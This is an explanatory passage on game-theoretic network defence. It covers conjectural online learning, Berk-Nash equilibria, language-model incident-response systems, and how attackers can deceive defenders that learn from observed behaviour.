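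Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one exploit in wide use may sometimes be better than updating the software, because mass attackers are unlikely to build another for the same version. If a second exploit now costs almost nothing, the exception seen with Internet Explorer could become common, and defenders who followed this advice would be exposed. Security companies could check this by repeating the analysis on records from 2026. If exploits have become cheaper, the records should show more pairs of attacks on different flaws in one software version, wider use of flaws that are hard to exploit, and a crossover well before 800 days.

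## How can a model be corrected while the attacker adapts?

A model that fits years of attack records can be out of date by the next intrusion, as the reports of AI-built exploits suggest. During an attack, a defender has to act on the model available, watch what happens and revise it. Hammar and colleagues, who used the NotPetya malware to show how a mistaken model delays the right response, developed a method for this called conjectural online learning. It is described in the journal article *Adaptive Security Response Strategies Through Conjectural Online Learning* (2025) and in a chapter of Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024).

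In most security games, both players know how the game works. Hammar and colleagues call this unrealistic because networks change and both sides often start with wrong information. In conjectural online learning, each player instead starts with a set of possible models, which may not include the true one.

### A game of hidden intrusions

In this game, an attacker compromises an organisation's servers over many steps, whereas the classification game in an earlier section was about a single record. At each step, the attacker either waits or tries to compromise one more server, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. The defender either waits or recovers all the servers, which removes the attacker but interrupts service.

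In the experiments, waiting costs the defender s^1.25 per step when s servers are compromised, which is 1 for one server and about 18 for ten. Recovery costs 1 if there was no intrusion and gains the defender 1 if there was. The attacker tries to maximize the defender's total cost.

The defender never sees s, the number of compromised servers. It sees only alerts, which ordinary users also set off, and uses them to calculate a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of s. The attacker sees the alerts, the true value of s and everything the defender has done. Hammar and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that it describes an insider, that nobody knows what a real attacker can see, and that it makes the game easier to solve. Outsiders can't see this much with most network detectors, so for those detectors the assumption is a worst case.

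### Why exact solutions become too slow

With one server, the belief is the probability b that the server is compromised. If only the current step counts, waiting has an expected loss of b and recovery has an expected loss of 1 − 2b, so recovery is better once b exceeds one third. Accounting for later steps changes the exact figure, but Hammar and colleagues prove that the defender always has a best response of recovering once b reaches some threshold. An attacker facing such a defender also has a threshold and gains by attacking only while b is below it, because recovery would immediately undo an attack made when b is high.

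With more servers, the belief is a list of probabilities, and a strategy must give an action for every possible list. If the defender rounds each probability to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible beliefs with one server, 184,756 with ten and more than 700 billion with 64. Real algorithms are more efficient than checking every possible belief, but the one Hammar and colleagues used to compute equilibria did not converge with ten servers.

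### Learning and planning in a loop

Conjectural online learning replaces the search for an equilibrium with a loop that the defender repeats at every step:

1. Keep one probability distribution over models of the system and another over how many steps ahead the attacker plans.
2. Update both by Bayes' rule when new alerts arrive.
3. Draw one guess from each distribution, then use the two guesses to update the belief about the servers and predict the attacker's behaviour.
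4. Choose the action with the lowest expected cost over the next few steps, assuming that the defender then goes back to a simple base rule.

The last step is called rollout, and its base rule in the experiments was to recover whenever the chance of an intrusion was at least 75%. The defender plans as if the guesses were true, even when the distributions are still spread over many models. The attacker runs a similar loop but also knows what the defender currently believes.

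One of the experiments supplies numbers for a small example of the update. In a "quiet" model, 5% of ordinary traffic and 30% of attack traffic set off a high-priority alert. In a "noisy" model, the figures are 30% and 80%. Suppose 20% of traffic comes from attackers and the defender considers the two models equally likely. The chance of a high-priority alert is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10 in the quiet model and 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40 in the noisy one. After one such alert, the probability of the noisy model is

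0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.8.

The choice of model affects what the defender should do about the alert. The probability that the alert came from an attacker is 60% in the quiet model (0.06/0.10) and 40% in the noisy model (0.16/0.40).

Hammar and colleagues prove that rollout never does worse than the base rule, but they measure both by the defender's current guess, which may be wrong. They also give a limit on how far rollout can be from the best possible strategy if the guess correctly predicts the next ℓ steps. The limit is the base rule's own distance from the best strategy, multiplied by

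2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Most of the experiments used γ = 0.99 and looked one step ahead, which gives a factor of 198. The factor drops below 1 only when the defender looks at least 528 steps ahead, and the computing time grows exponentially with that number. For the settings they tested, the limit is therefore too loose to be useful.

### Settling on a wrong model

To describe where the beliefs end up, Hammar and colleagues define the discrepancy of a model m as

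K(m) = E[ln(P(o | true model) / P(o | m))],

where o is what the player observes. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the earlier section, averaged over the situations that the player has actually been in. They prove that, as the game goes on, the probability on models with more than the smallest discrepancy in the set shrinks to zero. For models of the system, this requires that the system stop changing. Every possible observation must also have some chance of occurring under at least one model in the set.

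These are the models they call "consistent", although the smallest discrepancy may still be large. In the earlier sample, 30 of 50 attacks were high-rate. If the defender considered only two models, which predict shares of 25% and 40%, and gave them equal probabilities at the start, Bayes' rule would favour the 40% model by about 15,000 to 1 after that sample. The defender would be almost certain of a model that the earlier likelihood-ratio test rejected.

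One of the experiments has the same feature. Every attempted attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0% to 80%. If the defender could see each attempt, the 80% model would fit best, even though under that model the probability of 20 successes in a row is only about 1%. The defender could notice this poor fit by checking the best-fitting model against the data, not just comparing it with the other models, but the loop doesn't include such a check.

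### Berk-Nash equilibrium

A defender's actions also affect which data the defender sees, so a wrong model can go uncorrected if the actions based on it never produce data that would reveal the error. Economists describe this situation with the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. Hammar and colleagues adapt the equilibrium to their game, where it requires three conditions. Each player's strategy is a best response given that player's beliefs and planning limits. The beliefs include only the models that best fit the data these strategies produce. Finally, the pattern of play is stable, so it keeps producing the same kind of data.

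The two-rate game shows how much a defender can lose in such an equilibrium. In the version where a high-rate attack does 20 units of damage, suppose the defender flags 75% of high-rate traffic and 40% of attackers choose the high rate. The defender considers only static models, in which this share never responds to the defence. The static model with a 40% share has zero discrepancy, because the discrepancy covers only what happens at the current flagging rate. Under that model, changing the flagging rate for high-rate traffic would not change the expected loss, so the defender has no reason to change it. The defender keeps losing 1.84 per record, although flagging 76% would move every attacker to the low rate and cut the loss to 0.64.

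Hammar and colleagues prove that if conjectural online learning converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They do not prove that it always converges, and they give an example in which no such equilibrium exists. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the true game if the best-fitting models predict exactly what the players observe and both players can plan indefinitely far ahead, but neither condition is realistic for a defender with a deadline.

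### What the experiments tested

The experiments used a digital twin, a virtual copy of a company network. It has 64 virtual servers, of which 28 act as switches or gateways and 11 have known weaknesses. Hammar and colleagues ran 10 types of attack on it and published 6,400 recorded traces. They also measured alerts about 100,000 times to estimate how alerts depend on the number of compromised servers. Four of the five tests then ran in a simulation with ten servers. The fifth, a comparison with the Snort intrusion detector, ran on the twin.

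When the defender knew the system but not whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, its beliefs settled on the right answer after 5 steps. They took 18 steps when the defender didn't know whether the network had 9 or 12 clients, and never settled if the number of clients changed at every step. The defender's loss rose as its guess moved further from the truth.

Only two of the five tests left the true model out of the defender's set of models. For those two, Hammar and colleagues report how quickly the defender's beliefs settled, but they don't report how well the resulting defence worked. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how to defend a network with a wrong model, the question that motivated the method.

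They also compared computing times, which are averages of three runs.

| Method | Minutes to converge |
|---|---|
| Conjectural learning, 2 attacker types, 1 system model | 6.7 |
| Conjectural learning, 8 attacker types, 1 system model | 137.3 |
| Conjectural learning, 1 attacker type, 192 system models | 29.9 |
| Conjectural learning, 4 attacker types, 192 system models | 194.6 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) against a fixed attacker | 9.2 |
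| Reinforcement learning through self-play (NFSP) | About 919 |
| Fictitious play | About 4,800 |
| Repeated best responses | Did not converge |

Here, an attacker's type is the number of steps it plans ahead. Reinforcement learning finds a strategy by trial and error, and in fictitious play each side repeatedly responds to the other's average past behaviour. Hammar and colleagues warn that the methods' times are not directly comparable, because the slower methods look for a Nash equilibrium and make different assumptions about the players. Against an attacker who does not adapt, reinforcement learning took about as long as the smallest version of conjectural learning. Stability may matter more to an operator than speed, and the defender's cost was much steadier with conjectural learning than when both sides learned by repeated best responses, which made it keep cycling.

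In the Snort comparison, the traffic switched from the quiet model to the noisy one at step 50. Snort used one of two fixed rules, blocking the sources of either high-priority or medium-priority alerts. A fixed rule has trouble with such a switch. According to the models, blocking on high-priority alerts would stop 30% of attack traffic and 5% of client traffic before the switch, but 80% of attack traffic and 30% of client traffic afterwards. Conjectural learning and the high-priority rule blocked the least client traffic, while conjectural learning and the medium-priority rule blocked the most attack traffic.

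However, the learning defender's only two candidate models were the ones that generated the traffic. Snort's fixed rules did not include this information. A harder test would switch the traffic to a third pattern that neither model describes.

The attacker in that comparison also followed a script, attacking at every step from a false address whatever the defender did. In the simulations, the attacker adapted only by choosing when to attack. The simulation drew alerts according to the number of compromised servers, so the attacker could not pick a quieter technique or slow down to avoid an alert. The simulations therefore leave out evasion, the main way real attackers respond to a detector. Red-teamers could attack the same twin with methods they choose themselves, which would show whether the defender's beliefs still settle on something useful.

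Simulated tests can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the attacker. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited a simulation that researchers use to compare learned defenders. The simulator silently discards any command sent to a defending agent that is busy, but it still deducts a point if the command was to restore a machine. Two reference defenders, which scored about −191 and −131, avoid this penalty with extra code that checks whether an agent is busy. Without the check, their scores fell by about 100 and 146 points per episode, even though the second defender's executed actions were identical. A large gap between two scores may therefore come from how the simulator counts points, not from how well either defender handles an attack.

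### Checking a guess against what happened

Later work has applied similar ideas to incident response, which involves containing an attack and restoring the network. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning* (Hammar and Li, 2025) directly addresses wrong models. In contrast, *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) gives performance guarantees for a method that starts from a given model or simulator. It leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work, and its model includes random events but no adversary.

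Two studies from 2026 add a check that conjectural online learning lacks, comparing the current guess with the evidence and not only with rival guesses. In the earlier study, *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), a language model guesses the attacker's tactics and predicts which kinds of alert should follow. If too few of the predicted kinds appear in the log (the suggested minimum is 60%), a larger model, GPT-5.2, proposes a different guess. On four sets of recorded incidents, the system's plans had recovery times up to 23% shorter than those of general-purpose models. Recovery time here is a count of actions, and GPT-5.2 judged which actions were superfluous.

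Revising the guess contributed little to that result, and removing this step lengthened recovery less than removing either the special training or the planning. Gao, Hammar and Li suspect that the incidents were too short for revision to help much, since most needed only about five actions. Recorded attackers also cannot react, so a first guess is unlikely to go out of date.

In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026), a language model reconstructs the attack from the alerts, and software tests this account by replaying the attack on a digital twin with 33 components. If the replay and the real incident differ in which machines were affected, what access the attacker gained or which alerts appeared, the model revises its account. The experiments allowed one revision, so planning could start from an account that still did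 not match the incident.

| Scripted attacker | Actions identified before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 60% |
| Experienced | 76% | 87% |
| Expert | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are averages over the actions in each attack, with 20 attempts per attack. Two actions account for most of the improvement. The model identified one password-guessing attack in 11 attempts, up from 5, and one way of gaining higher privileges in 13, up from 3. The attacker labelled an expert was the easiest to reconstruct, so the labels describe how hard an attack is to carry out rather than to recognise. The published precision figures appear to come from before the revision, because the matching recall figures equal the unrevised averages, so it is unclear whether revision also added actions that never took place.

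The full system restored the network in 86% to 90% of trials, compared with 60% to 72% for the best general-purpose model in each scenario. But the system checked its repairs on the same twin that the experiment used to judge whether they had worked. A real twin would differ from the network it copies, so a mismatch could mean that either the guess about the attacker or the twin is wrong.

### Misleading a defender who learns

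Anyone who can trigger alerts can manipulate a defender who revises a model after every alert. Suppose the defender in the Bayes example blocks any source that is more likely than not to be an attacker. Under the quiet model, a high-priority alert means a 60% chance of an attack, which is enough for a block, but under the noisy model the same alert is not enough. An attacker could first send three harmless connections designed to trigger high-priority alerts. These would raise the probability of the noisy model from 50% to 98%, and the real attack would get through. The convergence theorem does not prevent this, because the noisy model is the best fit to the alerts the attacker has staged.

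*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyses a more thorough deception, in which an attacker consistently behaves as if they had different payoffs. In its example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The attacker then expects to gain 0.75 from either target and, by the usual convention, breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking A, so the defender loses 0.25 on average.

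Suppose the attacker behaves from the start as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker hits A and gains 1.5, twice as much as before, and the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. The defender cannot detect the deception, because an attacker who really valued A at 1 could behave identically.

Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the maximin strategy, the one that is safest against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing anyone, so it gains nothing by learning. The result applies to methods that learn from an attacker's best responses. Gan and colleagues include the three-strategy method of Haghtalab and colleagues among the work that relies on a truthful attacker. *Optimally Deceiving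 a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to general Stackelberg games and shows that the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly so, even when there are infinitely many to choose from.

The defender can respond by committing in advance to a policy that states what they will do after learning each possible set of payoffs. In the example, the defender could announce that if they learn that an even split is best, they will guard B only 49% of the time. An attacker pretending to value the targets equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretence, and would gain only 0.51, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly.

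But a careless policy can backfire. If the defender also reduced B's protection by one percentage point after honest behaviour, to 24%, B would become slightly more attractive than A. The attacker would hit B, and the defender would lose 0.76. Gan and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that computes the best policy for a finite list of possible attackers. Under that policy, none of the listed attackers gains by lying.

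For an unlimited or unknown set of attackers, they propose a policy based on quantal response. When several targets would be equally good for the attacker the defender expects, the defender picks one at random, favouring those where an attack does less harm, and steers the attack there with tiny changes in protection. A lying attacker can't then count on hitting the target they secretly prefer. In the two-target example, this reduces the attacker's gain from lying from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than the 0.75 they would get from honesty.

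In simulations with randomly generated attackers, ignoring manipulation made little difference. It did much more damage when the list of possible attackers included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because every other attacker could gain by imitating that one. The best policy then recovered most of what the defender would have had against honest attackers, and the quantal policies usually did better than ignoring manipulation but worse than the best policy. Such an attacker is an obvious type for a security team to consider, so the simulations that include one are probably more relevant.

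These results assume that the attacker never drops the pretence and that the learning period is too short to matter. An intruder could instead drop it once the defence changes, like the earlier intruder who used only low-rate attacks until the defender stopped flagging high-rate traffic. Attackers lose nothing by that pretence, because both rates give them the same payoff while the defender flags 75% of high-rate traffic.

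A defender can also decline to learn from the attacker's behaviour. Gan and colleagues note that defences built on fixed bounds or probabilities for the attacker's payoffs are immune to this manipulation, though weaker than a defence based on accurate information. In the two-rate game, a defender who flags 75% of high-rate traffic regardless of the log loses 0.64 per record. A defender who trusts the log loses 0.40 per record while the attackers use the low rate and 1.00 once they switch to the high rate. Trusting the log is therefore better only if the attackers use the low rate more than 60% of the time. The 75% rate is calculated from the attackers' payoffs, so a defender who uses it still needs an estimate of those payoffs from a source that the attackers do not control.
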